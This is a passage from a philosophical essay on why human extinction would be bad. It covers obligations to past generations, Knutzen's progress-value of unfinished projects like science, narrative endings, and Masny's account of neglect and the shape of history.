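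One difficulty is that our ancestors gave us most of these benefits without asking. Robert Nozick argued that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Even if we owe a debt, it may be smaller than Ord needs. A woman whose teachers taught her well might owe it to them to teach the students she has, but she would not owe it to them to make sure there are always students.

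Knutzen makes a similar point about past injustice. Ord also gives past injustice as a reason to care about our survival, since only people can make amends for what people did. We should remember past wrongs and repair the damage where we can, but Knutzen thinks this gives us no reason to make sure the species continues. If there are going to be people, we ought to make institutions fair, but whether there should be people is a separate question.

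Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard gave a more exact argument in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020). They addressed people who think an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody who exists at some time. Extinction is a problem for this view because the people it prevents never exist and so cannot be wronged. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction could wrong people in the past. On their account, if someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, because she reasonably thinks it will let others achieve a greater good, those others wrong her if they fail to promote that good.

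In Kaczmarek and Beard's main example, Jeff needs a new liver. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most of us think Jeff has wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard think we treat people in the past the same way if they gave up a great deal for a future that we then throw away.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that their account of what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous, and that they assume without argument that existing can benefit people. She also argued that we cannot betray our ancestors' trust, because trust requires an agreement. In her example, she gives her neighbors a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's college, and they buy a new kitchen instead. She thinks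 they have broken no trust.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbors betray a kind of trust but may have a good enough excuse. The trust rests on the giver's expectation that they would respond to the moral reasons her gift created, not on an agreement. Kaczmarek and Beard also say that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so they don't need to specify when we have done enough with it. How much we must do depends on how much more worthwhile we could make it, how much we would have to give up, and whether we would be inclined to bear that burden anyway. They accept that no one can oblige you to give up more than that person gave up.

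They point out that most people think it is possible to harm a child by creating it to live in misery, so it seems arbitrary to deny that a happy life can be good for the child who gets it. They also appeal to gratitude. Many of us would never have been born if Arkhipov had agreed to launch the torpedo, so we can't say he made us better off than we would have been, but we are still grateful to him.

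Kaczmarek and Beard's account works best for people like Arkhipov, who could see that the whole future might be at stake. It is harder to apply to most sacrifices in history. A farmer who went hungry so that her children could eat has already achieved her aim if they grew up. She may never have thought about people a thousand years later, or considered their lives part of what her hunger was for. Kaczmarek and Beard could still say that she enabled those lives, but their principle applies only if she reasonably judged that her sacrifice would make the greater good possible.

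They avoid a different problem by saying that we owe it to past people to respond to moral reasons, not to their wishes. Otherwise we might be obliged to carry out a medieval king's crusade. One commenter on *What We Owe the Past*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, took it to claim that we should give some weight to what people in the past believed, and thought many of the arguments for this were flawed. But if past people's wishes don't count, it matters less who made the sacrifice. We have to do as much good with it as we can, which requires knowing independently which future would be best.

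This argument depends only on individual sacrifices and what later people make of them, like the grandmother's work on the hillside and her granddaughter's olives, so it doesn't require a story about humanity. It also gives no special place to human achievement. If AI systems turned the work of past generations into long and happy lives for everyone, those generations' sacrifices would be very worthwhile, and the dead would have no complaint of this kind against the people in the town who hear about their vaccine from an AI system.

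### What talk of growing up takes for granted

People who say that humanity is an adolescent assume that it has a normal course of growth and that we can tell where we are on it. Augustine also matched the ages of the world to the stages of a human life, but he put his own time in old age. Ord, writing only sixteen centuries later, puts humanity in adolescence. On his scale, which compares humanity's potential lifespan to a single human life, sixteen centuries is less than seven weeks.

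The claim that people are immature can support prudence, but it has often been used to justify ruling them, as Europeans did with other peoples. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that his principle of liberty did not apply to "backward" societies, whose people he considered still in their nonage, and that despotism was a legitimate way to govern them if it improved them. If humanity as a whole is too immature for its own power, someone could argue that it needs a guardian, and a very capable AI system would be an obvious choice. Ord and Amodei don't argue this, and the first danger on Amodei's list is that AI systems might take over. But they share the premise, so they need a further reason to reject the conclusion. Kant supplied one in his 1784 essay on enlightenment. He thought that guardians who do people's thinking for them keep them immature, and that people learn to use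 their reason only by using it.

Children normally become adults, so describing humanity as growing up can also make one future look like the natural one. Amodei has written of a civilization that "made it through to adulthood", meaning one that has dealt with the risks of powerful AI and uses the technology with skill and compassion. A society that survived by deciding never to build powerful AI would not have grown up in this sense. UIC Law Library describes Amodei's adult civilization as mature and space-faring, though a species could surely be wise without leaving its planet.

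Ord denies that he is presenting an inevitable arc of history or a morality tale about pride and its fall, and says our choices can still make all the difference. His images are not always consistent. In his introduction he hopes that we can "pull back from the precipice", but he told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he thinks of it not as a cliff to pull back from but as a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey. Someone who pulls back from a cliff can stay where she is or go another way, but someone on a journey has to get across the dangerous stretch. The difference matters for AI because a person who accepts the first image might reasonably ask whether to go forward at all.

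Stories about humanity can also hide who is doing what. A small minority of the people alive in 1962 nearly started a nuclear war, not humanity as a whole. Amodei writes that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", but he doesn't say there that those handing it over include his own company and its competitors. Elsewhere in the essay he is more direct, and warns that the wealth from AI could give a small group of people effective control of government policy.

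Ord still has a good reason to speak of humanity. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2020), he admits that humanity "is not a coherent agent" but asks readers to take its perspective because people who think only about their own country will do too little. Suppose a program to prevent pandemics would cost 10 and bring benefits worth 100, spread evenly over two hundred countries. Each country would gain only 0.5, so none would pay for it alone, but together they would gain ten times what they spent. We can see this by adding up the benefits to everyone, without imagining humanity as one person with a life story.

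Adding up benefits doesn't tell us who should decide. MacAskill says that people now alive should "act as trustees for all of humanity", since future people cannot vote. But a trustee normally has a document that sets out her duties and a court that can remove her, and future people can provide neither. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, adds that people who discuss extinction don't clearly agree on what "humanity" means, and that their understanding of it often depends on what they value about human beings. Two trustees might therefore work equally hard for humanity and protect different things. One might think she had done her duty if healthy people still lived in the town in three hundred years, while the other thought that what mattered about humanity had already been lost.

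## Unfinished projects and good endings

If humanity died out next year, physicists would leave behind general relativity and quantum mechanics, two very successful theories that nobody has managed to combine. Someone who regrets extinction only because it prevents happy lives would see no further loss in leaving this work unfinished, but Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, did.

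In his 1978 essay "On Maximizing Happiness", Bennett denied that the happiness people would enjoy is a reason to create them. He still took what he called a "pro-humanity stand". He described history as a great "biological and spiritual adventure" and hinted that people might have some duty to finish important business. But as Knutzen points out, Bennett regarded this stand as a personal preference and doesn't seem to have thought his reasons should convince anyone else.

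Knutzen tries to turn the preference into a reason that other people could share. He begins with our closest relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos. They live much as they did millions of years ago, so what they will be like in two hundred years is not a very interesting question. Humans, by contrast, pass on what they learn, and later generations add to it. This was slow at first, and our ancestors took about a million years to get from their first style of stone tools to the second. But less than four centuries passed between the first description of a cell and the decoding of the human genome.

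Knutzen concludes that people are nowhere near the limit of what their culture can do. The evidence for this is a little weaker than he suggests, because rapid progress doesn't show how much is left to find. A prospector who found most of his gold in the past week may have nearly emptied the river. But Knutzen's argument requires only that important work remains, and the two theories in physics are enough to show that.

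### Projects that can be finished

Knutzen calls a project telic if it has a goal that people can reach or get closer to. His main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. People are closer to that goal than they were in 1600, even if human minds turn out to be too limited to reach it. Painting seems to have no goal of this kind. After visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years, which an astronomer could not say about astronomy. It makes no sense to ask how much painting is left to do, though we can ask whether it would be good for people to go on painting.

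Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of finishing a project or bringing it nearer to its goal. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher who has written on why we care about future generations, relies mostly on perpetuation-value. He thinks people who value something usually want it to last, so extinction would destroy what they care about. Knutzen replies that, on this view, it would be good enough for each generation if its culture never changed again. He thinks we also have reason to want our culture to develop.

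Not every unfinished project is worth finishing. In Knutzen's example, a climber has a reason to reach the top only if getting there would be worthwhile, perhaps as an accomplishment. His claim is about valuable projects that people have already begun, and he doesn't claim that history is better the more achievements it contains.

He leaves out the duty to feed hungry people because, like the duty to make amends for past injustice, it applies only if there will be people. But the hope of finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to keep the species going.

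Since nobody can finish science alone, Knutzen compares it to a relay race, in which only one runner crosses the finish line but the whole team wins. He imagines a race with vast numbers of runners that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners matter as much to the result as the late ones, and if the team wins, they win too, even though they died long before. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team is a being with interests of its own, so Knutzen doesn't have to treat humanity as such a being.

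The comparison gives an answer to Kant's puzzle about the early generations who work on a building they will never live in. On Knutzen's account, they share in the achievement even though they never enjoy the result. But runners in a relay know which race they are in. Babylonian scribes recorded eclipses partly because they took them for omens, and centuries later the astronomer Ptolemy used some of their records to work out how the moon moves. It is not clear whether the scribes took part in Ptolemy's project or only left behind something useful to it. Knutzen can leave this open, because he thinks it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's achievements mainly because of one's own small contribution, and people who contributed nothing can still be glad that a project succeeded.

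### Meaning as distinct from welfare

Knutzen doubts that scientific progress is good only because it makes people's lives better, though he finds this view attractive. He thinks that if future physicists discovered a single theory of all the forces, the discovery would be meaningful even if nobody was better off as a result. He also thinks we can judge this without knowing how well off the physicists are.

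Knutzen borrows the idea of meaning from Susan Wolf, who holds that a person's life has meaning when she is actively engaged in worthwhile projects. Meaning in this sense is different from happiness. Wolf also thinks that once a life is meaningful enough, the person may have no self-interested reason to want more meaning. Knutzen extends the idea to history by distinguishing a future that contains many meaningful lives from one that is meaningful as a whole. He imagines that a million years from now people have taken their culture as far as it can go. They still have friends, make art and think about the quantum world, so their lives may be full of meaning, but there is no more progress. On Masny's account, the shape of history depends on whether people keep up what earlier generations made, so such a standstill need not be a defect.

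Suppose that in a long future, 100 billion people live with a welfare of 6 each, and science never advances. In a shorter future, 60 billion people live with the same welfare each and complete science. Total welfare is 600 billion in the first future and 360 billion in the second. Knutzen thinks we could still have a reason to choose the second because it is more meaningful.

A defender of the additive view can agree by counting understanding as a good in itself, as she could count human discovery. To test whether Knutzen has identified a kind of narrative value, we need two histories in which people reach the same understanding in different ways. Suppose that in one, a space probe returns with a textbook from a long-dead civilization, and physicists learn the complete theory from it in a year. In the other, they work out the same theory from what they and their predecessors already know.

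Knutzen says that possessing a systematic understanding of nature would be wonderful and that reaching it would be an awesome achievement. The textbook provides the understanding without most of the achievement, as the encyclopedia did for Velleman's reader. If the second history is better, the extra value is narrative value, which comes from the connection between the last discovery and the earlier ones. Whether a history would lack this value if AI systems finished the work is a further question.

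### Why the value has a limit

Knutzen says that progress-value is bounded, because a project can't be more than complete. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows the idea:

progress-value of a history = the sum, over its projects, of (value of the finished project × share completed)

Suppose completing science is worth 10 units and people are 40 percent of the way there. If they died out now, 6 units would be lost. If they died out at 90 percent, 1 unit would be lost, and after science was complete, nothing would be. Welfare has no such limit, because another happy century always adds to the total. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how much of nature remains to be understood.

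He thinks this makes his view historical in a way that rival views are not. If only total welfare matters, one enormous generation could be better than a trillion smaller ones, as long as it contained more welfare. On that view, the only reason to prefer a long future is that the Earth can't hold that many people at once.

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) argues that Knutzen's view also treats time and space alike. He compares two futures in which billions of people complete science, one in fifty years and the other in five thousand. Engagement and collaboration are the same in both, but fewer people work at any one time in the longer one. He thinks these futures are equally meaningful. This seems right, but it shows only that the length of the project doesn't matter. Even in the fifty-year version, later discoveries depend on earlier ones, so their order could still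 matter.

### Lights that nobody sees

Knutzen raises an awkward objection to his own view. Suppose people could form a long chain of lights that would look beautiful from space. If nobody will ever see it from there and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it, they have no reason to form it. If the value of progress doesn't come from anyone's welfare, a history of progress may be just as pointless.

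He answers that science is different because people organize it around something of real value, achieve it together and find meaning in taking part. Calling it pointless merely because it doesn't increase welfare assumes that only welfare matters. This is a fair reply, but it depends on people benefiting in some way or at least understanding what they have found. If the final proof sat in an archive that nobody ever opened, the theory would be complete but much like the chain of lights. So progress-value seems to need someone who understands the result, even if they are no better off for it.

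A reviewer of the paper asked whose business is unfinished. For much of history, only privileged people in a limited range of cultures could take part in science, and they sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's valuable projects. Knutzen says that "humanity's business" is a placeholder for all human business of the right kind, whatever that may be. He adds that losing a project can be bad even if the project isn't universal, and that science now appeals to people very widely. He says that what to do when two valuable projects conflict is a separate question of justice.

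That question can be hard to keep separate. Many Native Hawaiians have opposed the building of a giant telescope on Mauna Kea, a mountain they hold sacred. An astronomer who tells them that the telescope is humanity's business presents one group's project as everyone's and treats the Native Hawaiians' as an obstacle. Knutzen doesn't make this mistake, but his phrase makes it easier to make.

His view also implies that extinction would not be bad in this way if people had never taken on telic projects or had finished them all. He admits that many will find this very implausible if they take his view as a complete account of why extinction is bad, but he offers it as one reason among several.

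Masny thinks that Knutzen need not accept even this much. If meaning in history works the way Wolf thinks it does in a life, art and moral work must count too, and nobody ever finishes those. Builders have worked on the Sagrada Família in Barcelona for more than 140 years, and when they complete it, people will still have a reason to make art. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but keeping people free takes continual effort. Masny also argues that a species with no projects would have a reason to start some. Wolf describes a person, whom she calls the Blob, who drifts through life in "hazy passivity". The Blob has a reason to start a project, and so would a humanity that lived the same way. Extinction would deprive humanity of the chance to do so.

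In response to Masny, Knutzen can accept that collective meaning is like meaning in a life, in which case our reasons to continue don't run out when science is complete. Or he can say that the two are different, but then he needs a new argument for believing in collective meaning. The first option seems better, because he would give up only the claim that collective meaning has a natural end point. Wolf thinks a life can be meaningful enough, and if the same is true of a history, there might still be a limit of another kind.

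Knutzen doesn't say how to weigh meaning against welfare. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that any view that values something besides the welfare of future people will face conflicts between the two that it can't plausibly resolve. He therefore prefers the view that only welfare counts, although he grants that it seems less plausible at first. Kindness and honesty also conflict, so the objection is serious only if every way of settling the conflict with welfare is unacceptable. Knutzen says progress could have some weight even if welfare almost always outweighed it.

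### How an ending affects the whole

Bennett and Knutzen regret that the story might stop too soon. Other philosophers have asked whether it can end well, since it must end sometime. In *Death, futility, and the proleptic power of narrative ending* (2010), Joshua Seachris asks why many people feel that life is futile if there is nothing beyond the natural world. The stars will burn out long after anyone we know has died, so it is odd that this troubles us now.

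Hauskeller (2017), in *Joshua W. Seachris on Cosmic Futility and the importance of narrative endings*, explains Seachris's view that people tend to think worthwhile things last, other things being equal, because of how we respond to stories. A story can contain a great deal of sorrow and still be a happy one, but a sad ending makes it a sad story. The ending matters partly because of what happens in it and partly because it is the ending. Seachris thinks a meta-narrative, a large account of the world, affects us in the same way. On his view, our response is proleptic, meaning that we respond to the ending before it comes.

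He gives the example of a love affair, which you would enjoy less now if you knew it was going to end badly. He thinks that people who believe the natural world is all there is are in a similar position, because their story ends in death and dissolution. A Christian believes in a life that never ends, but this story can still have a good ending in the sense that its conflicts are resolved and there is no more pain or sorrow, as in a fairy tale whose characters live happily ever after.

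Seachris says in a note that endings have this influence on our judgments whether or not they should. His argument therefore explains well why people find extinction depressing, but it doesn't show that extinction makes their lives worse. The people who thought Jen's happy life was less desirable with five mildly pleasant years at the end also gave weight to an ending, and they may have been wrong. Seachris says it would be unreasonable to deny that someone is happy just because their happiness won't last forever.

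Hauskeller objects that an action's futility depends on its goal. If he studies hard to become a decent philosopher and becomes one, his work is not futile, even if the solar system later perishes. A divorce is a failure because the couple wanted the marriage to last, but nobody had reason to expect humanity to last forever. He also wonders whether Seachris has the explanation backwards. Perhaps we care about endings because we want good things to last, and after a bad ending they have no chance of returning.

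This is a good answer to someone who thinks that nothing matters unless it lasts forever, but many projects do need people to continue them for a while. Scheffler asks us to suppose that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our own deaths. He thinks that many of the things we do would then matter less to us. Someone looking for a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop would have little reason to continue her research, though she wouldn't need humanity to last a billion years. Kauppinen uses "meaning horizon" for the point after which humanity's survival no longer affects the worth of what we do now. That point might be a century away for the researcher and a few weeks away for someone planning a party.

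Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a discussion of Scheffler's work, takes a more practical line, arguing that it is wise to forget that humanity will end unless you study such risks for a living, because the thought demoralizes people to no purpose. If Seachris is right about how strongly endings affect us, this is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether humanity's ending has to be bad.

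### How humanity could end well

Brooke Alan Trisel argues in *Human Extinction, Narrative Ending, and Meaning of Life* (2016) that human extinction would not make life meaningless. He accepts for the sake of argument that the naturalist account of the world is a story. But he points out that the couple in Seachris's example know that their relationship will end badly, whereas we know only that humanity will end, not that it will end badly.

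He also denies that what people make needs to last forever. Suppose humanity will survive another 100,000 years. If a scientist finds a cure for cancer and immediately loses it, that is tragic, because people will go on suffering. But if the cure disappears only when humanity does, nothing is lost, because she wanted to help people and there are none left to help.

Trisel thinks that for a story to end well, its main conflicts should be resolved. In the human story, the conflict is between what people most want, such as never to die, and a world in which they can't have it. He thinks we can resolve it by giving up the desires we can't satisfy. Seachris replied to an earlier version of this idea that many people would find it difficult to give up these desires. Trisel answers that forgiving someone is also difficult, but people do it and are better off. He adds that our limits make achievement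 possible, because walking on the moon would mean little if we could jump there.

In the ending he hopes for, people overcome many obstacles and last a long time before dying out through no fault of their own. They learn how life began and find a "Theory of Everything". They know their works will be lost, but this doesn't matter to them, and they have come to accept their limits.

Accepting a bad situation is reasonable only when we can't change it. A man imprisoned for years for a crime he didn't commit may find peace when he stops wanting to leave, but his story hasn't ended well. Similarly, it would be a poor ending if people calmly accepted a disaster they could still prevent. Trisel avoids this problem by imagining an extinction that is nobody's fault, though people might still decide too quickly that nothing can be done.

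His account of meaning causes a deeper problem. He finds it unclear what it would be for humanity to have a meaning as a group, beyond the meaning in people's lives, and prefers to say that the meaning of human life is the sum of the meaning in individual lives. But a sum is the same in any order. If the wisest and most accomplished people live in the last century instead of a thousand years earlier, the total doesn't change, so it shouldn't matter that they come at the end. He might reply that their acceptance gives more meaning to the lives that came before, much as a later success can redeem earlier effort. But he would need to explain how it could do this for people who never struggled with the same problem.

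### Whether the date matters

In *On becoming extinct* (2002), James Lenman doubts that it matters, from an impersonal point of view, when humanity ends. Toby Handfield reports in *A good exit*, a paper on how our species should end, that Lenman compares the thought of extinction to the feeling of a couple who had planned to have children and learn that they can't. It would still be bad for us to be the last generation, because many of the movements and enterprises we care about need people to carry them on.

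But some generation has to be the last, because eventually the universe will be too cold and dark for life. If humanity ends in 2300 rather than 2900, different people will suffer this misfortune. Lenman concludes that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when humanity ends. According to Trisel, Lenman also considers whether humanity should last as long as possible because human beings and their works are valuable in themselves. He answers that great works of music or literature are not obviously more valuable for being longer.

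Handfield accepts that every possible history has a last generation, but points out that this doesn't make the reasons for and against delaying extinction equal. If the people of 2300 can put off extinction until 2900, they benefit. The people of 2900 can't complain about being the last generation, since otherwise they would never have existed. Each generation that might be the last therefore has a reason to keep the species going. Handfield thinks these are our strongest reasons against extinction, and that they belong mainly to the people who would live near the end.

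Lenman's argument is about the misfortune of being last. It doesn't rebut the view that more happy lives make the world better, because extinction in 2900 rather than 2300 would allow six more centuries of them. Knutzen has another answer, which is that extinction in 2300 might come when physicists are halfway to a complete theory, while extinction in 2900 might come after they have found it. The comparison with literature supports Knutzen here. A finished novel may be no better for being long, but a novel that breaks off in the ninth chapter is worse than one with an ending.

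Lenman could reply that people will always be in the middle of something. Knutzen himself says that we may add new projects, so any date might leave some business unfinished. But some interruptions are worse than others. It would be a greater pity for humanity to end before anyone knew how life began than before anyone had finished classifying the beetles.

### Finishing and carrying on

Suppose the people of a valley are compiling the first dictionary of their language, and they also hold a dance every midsummer. If an earthquake killed them all the year after they completed the dictionary, we might be glad that they had finished it. We couldn't say the same about the dance, because they were never trying to finish dancing. Knutzen can explain why the earthquake would have been worse, in one respect, before they finished the dictionary. But he needs Scheffler, or someone else who cares about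 keeping things going, to explain what is bad about the loss of the dance.

Wanting a good ending can be a reason not to carry on. If an ending affects the value of a whole history, it might be better for humanity to end with the discovery of a complete theory than to live quietly for another ten thousand years. Knutzen's view doesn't imply this, because he says that extinction would no longer prevent any progress, not that it would be an improvement. People in the quiet years could still have good and meaningful lives.

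Trisel's own examples show a drawback of his ideal ending. He asks what Einstein's life would have been like if there had been nothing left to discover. A gifted physicist born after people have found the Theory of Everything would be in that position. It doesn't follow that we should leave discoveries for later generations to make. Nobody would admire a doctor who hid a cure so that her students could have the satisfaction of finding it. The choice is less clear for knowledge that has no practical use, because having the answer and looking for it may both be valuable.

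People could also finish a project and then lose what they had gained. Suppose they complete the theory in 2500, but by 2900 nobody can follow the proofs. Hauskeller would say that what they accomplished remains accomplished, so on the simple formula for progress-value nothing may have been lost. But Knutzen also values possessing the understanding, which the people of 2900 no longer do. Trisel's reason for not minding the loss of the cancer research doesn't apply either, because there are still people who could use or enjoy the theory. The trouble with this history is that people failed to look after work they had finished.

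## Conserving what earlier generations made: Masny's account of the shape of history

The people of 2900 cannot follow their ancestors' proofs because somebody stopped teaching the theory. Masny thinks that such failures explain why the shape of history matters. He reaches this view after concluding that none of the three accounts of a life's shape works for a history.

### Progress as a good in itself

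On the location account, happy lives, just acts and relations of equality would add more value to a history the later they came. On the pattern account, an upward trend in any of these would make the world better, whatever caused it. Franz Brentano, who taught philosophy in Vienna in the late nineteenth century, had already proposed a similar general principle, which he called *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. He thought it better for things to go from bad to good than from good to bad, even if the total good is the same.

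Masny tests the location and pattern accounts with a world that the philosopher Johann Frick invented for another purpose. Its people, like mayflies, lay eggs and die before the eggs hatch, leaving nothing else behind, so no generation can help or harm the next. Suppose storms and earthquakes become rarer over time, and three successive generations score 2, 5 and 8. Or suppose the disasters become more common, and the scores are 8, 5 and 2. On both accounts the improving history is still better, but on reflection Masny thinks the two are equally good.

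A defender of the pattern account could say that a trend has value only where generations affect one another. Masny calls this restriction ad hoc, but there may be a good reason for it. Kamm's lottery winner is the same person who had the bad marriage, so her fortunes can rise even though the marriage didn't lead to the win. Mayfly generations that leave each other nothing may not share a history, any more than three people on different planets share a life. If they don't, some of that world's inhabitants were luckier than others, but nothing in it has improved.

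That answer doesn't help with Masny's other case, in which people do share a history. Their languages, art and science stay much the same, and only their food changes. In one version fruit and vegetables start bland and slowly become delicious, and in the other they slowly lose their taste. Eating is a large part of life, so the difference in pleasure could be large. Masny still sees no reason to prefer either version. A defender could exclude pleasure from the goods whose trends matter, as with Dorsey's pleasure machines, but would again have to explain why. With both restrictions, not much is left of Brentano's simple principle.

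Masny admits that not everyone will share these judgments. He takes the cases to show that his first intuition was too broad, and he compares that intuition to the thought that death is always bad for the person who dies. We give up that thought when we consider someone who would otherwise have had only pain ahead, and we then ask why death is bad in the cases where it is. Similarly, he thinks we should try to explain why Improvement is typically better than Decline, not why it always is.

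### Found and lost equality

The narrative account already has this form. Applied to history, it attributes the extra value to such things as learning from earlier generations' mistakes or bringing their efforts to success. The mayflies can't do these things, and people whose vegetables happen to taste better haven't done them. Masny doubts that one generation's lessons can cancel another's suffering, but he also has an objection that doesn't depend on this doubt.

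Masny compares two histories. In Found Equality, people are very unequal at first, and each generation is more equal than the last, but only because people keep stumbling on new resources that happen to help the worst off. In Lost Equality, people start out equal, then neglect their relations of equality until these crumble. The equal periods last equally long in both histories, and the changes are either too slow for people to notice or make no difference to them when noticed. Masny thinks that neither history contains more learning from mistakes or more successful effort than the other, and yet Found Equality seems better. If so, the narrative account has left something out.

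A defender of the narrative account could add another relation to the list, perhaps the loss of something valuable. Masny replies that it's already unclear what unifies the list. If you stub your toe one day and eat a delicious salad the next, the salad doesn't cancel the pain, and Velleman doesn't make clear what sets learning and successful effort apart from this case. Kauppinen's answer is merited success, but nobody merited the equality in Found Equality. Masny concludes that the narrative account can either have one unifying idea and miss Found Equality, or cover it with a list that nothing unifies.

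### Why neglect is bad

Masny's own account has two premises. The first is conservatism about value, a view that G. A. Cohen defended. Cohen held that we have a reason to keep certain valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. We have no reason to keep one ordinary ten-dollar bill rather than another, but we do have a reason to keep the Golden Gate Bridge, even if engineers could replace it with a more impressive one. The reason applies to everyone, including people who will never see the bridge, though a much better replacement could outweigh it. The right way to treat a valuable thing also depends on what kind of thing it is. Nobody should try to make a firework last, and a language would not survive for long if people stopped it from changing.

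Philosophers dispute this premise. In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022), O'Brien argues that Cohen's examples don't favor his view over more standard theories of value. He thinks a different case does, at least for someone who shares Cohen's attitude. She wakes up with no memory and doesn't know whether some valuable thing existed only in the past, or exists now and will go on existing for the same length of time. O'Brien thinks her judgment about the case supports Cohen's view. The support is modest, because the people who need convincing are those who don't share the attitude. She may also just prefer good things to be in her future, as Parfit's patient preferred his surgery to be in his past.

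The first premise is about what people have reason to do, but Masny needs a claim about what makes the world worse. He starts from the idea, which Parfit and Larry Temkin discuss, that it is bad in itself when people deceive others or break promises, even if no harm follows. He extends this to the destruction or neglect of valuable parts of a culture, such as its languages, traditions, works of art, shared projects and relations of equality. Declining histories typically contain more such neglect than improving ones, so Improvement is typically better.

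Suppose that in Decline (8, 5, 2) people let a fine body of oral poetry die out because nobody bothers to learn it, and that this neglect is bad to degree 3. If nobody neglects anything comparable in Improvement, then Improvement is worth 15 and Decline 12. Masny subtracts the 3 points for the neglect rather than for the downward slope. If a volcano had killed everyone who knew the poems, he would subtract nothing, because on his account a loss counts only if it is linked to what some agent did or failed to do.

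He doesn't count successful conservation as adding value either. If looking after valuable things were good in itself, we would have a reason to make them just to look after them, which would be like making promises for the sake of keeping them.

A defender of the additive view could accept most of this. The neglect happens at a particular time, so she can subtract the 3 points from that period and then add up the periods as usual. She would have to give up only Broome's condition that we can value each period without looking at any other, because we need to know what earlier generations left people to tell whether they are neglecting a tradition or never had one. Masny himself gives no weight to the pattern of good and bad periods, so his disagreement with the additive view is smaller than it first appears.

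### What the narrative account can still explain

Velleman contrasts effort that leads to success with effort that goes to waste. If earlier generations worked to achieve the equality in Lost Equality, their descendants wasted that effort, and a defender of the narrative account can say that this waste makes the history worse. Kauppinen makes the same complaint about an imagined Martin Luther King who opens a theme park.

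Masny says only that the history begins with equality, so perhaps nobody worked for it. The first settlers of an empty island, for example, might all have started with the same tools and equally good land. In that case, Kauppinen's formula gives a different answer. Suppose we treat the generations as one agent, equality is a goal worth 6, and neglect contributes −1 because it undoes equality completely. The narrative value of the neglect is −5.4 if people deserved their equality to a degree of 0.9, but only −0.6 if they deserved it to a degree of 0.1.

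On Masny's account, the badness of neglect is proportional to the value of what people neglect, so how they came by it shouldn't matter. It is hard to decide whether it does. If a family lets a beautiful painting rot in a damp attic, the loss of the painting is the same whether their grandmother painted it or found it at a market. But if she painted it, they have also wasted years of her work. Masny's account explains the loss in both cases, and the narrative account explains why it is worse to neglect the painting she made.

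Found Equality and Lost Equality also differ in more than their order, because luck ends the inequality in the first and neglect ends the equality in the second. If luck caused both changes, with a new mine making people equal in one history and an old mine running out in the other, Masny's own account would make the two histories equally good. The comparison is therefore good evidence that neglect is bad, but a defender of the narrative account can agree and say that neglect is one of the connections between events that matter. Masny grants that someone could call his view a version of the narrative account, but he finds the label "admissible, but unhelpful", like calling hedonism a version of the theory that a list of different things makes a life go well.

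The narrative account also explains some cases that Masny's doesn't. People eradicated smallpox by studying it, inventing vaccines and cooperating for decades. The virus could instead have mutated and disappeared by itself on the same date. Nobody neglects anything in either history, so Masny has no reason to think the real one has the better shape. Many of us would think it does, because the disease ended as a result of what people did. Similarly, if physicists found their final theory in an alien textbook instead of working it out, Masny could count that as worse only if the textbook led people to abandon a project they should have continued.

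A person could accept both explanations. Masny would object that they share no underlying idea, and that a single explanation is better when it covers the cases. But it would be odd to ignore the difference between the two endings of smallpox to get a tidier theory.

### Revolutions and plateaus

Masny thinks it is bad to destroy valuable parts of a culture, but he argues that he need not regret the Industrial Revolution overall. He says much of what it swept away, such as feudalism and widespread illiteracy, was not worth keeping, and its benefits can outweigh its losses. He cites an estimate that about 84 percent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with less than 10 percent in recent years. He thinks most of us have mixed feelings about the Industrial Revolution, since we welcome the fall in poverty but regret the damage to nature and the pressure on local ways of speaking.

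This is a good answer, though it leaves open how much relief from poverty would make up for the loss of a language. Masny gives no way to weigh the two, and he accepts that, on his view, one history could be better than another even though everyone in it is worse off.

A history that stays level raises a different problem. In what Masny calls Plateau, humanity has mixed fortune throughout, with scores of, say, 5, 5 and 5. The total is 15, as in Improvement, but many people would prefer Improvement. Nothing declines in Plateau, so it is not obvious that anyone has neglected anything.

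Masny replies that conserving something sometimes requires changing it. The Grand Canyon needs only protection, but people keep an art alive by trying new forms and subjects, and a culture that stopped changing would be dying. As Scheffler puts it, "Survival is successful change." Masny's other example is the fight against malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year. People who continue that fight have to look for new treatments and improve clinics, and they will usually make some progress. A civilization that goes many generations without any improvement has probably failed to conserve something.

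The word "probably" matters because people might search for a cure in every generation and never find one, and then Masny has to say that their level history is as good as one that improves. He accepts such exceptions. Malaria is also an awkward example for him, because the people who fight it want the fight to end, and nobody would mourn the campaign once the disease was gone. If people gave up the campaign halfway, the obvious objections would be that children were still dying and that the goal was still out of reach. The second objection is about Knutzen's progress-value. Knutzen objected that conservatism attaches no value to cultural change for the better. Masny agrees that this is strictly true, but he thinks a culture almost never stands still unless something has gone wrong.

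### Bad luck and Easter Island

Masny's account gives no reason to think a decline is worse if it happens purely by bad luck. He considers Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, as a possible example. The island is about 2,300 miles from Chile and had a limited supply of timber, so its people may always have been doomed. Following Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, Masny describes a society that Polynesian settlers founded around 800, and that peaked around 1200 and then declined until Europeans first came in the eighteenth century. He argues that bad luck was not the only cause, because rival tribes used up timber and labor competing to put up nearly a thousand stone statues, some weighing 75 tons.

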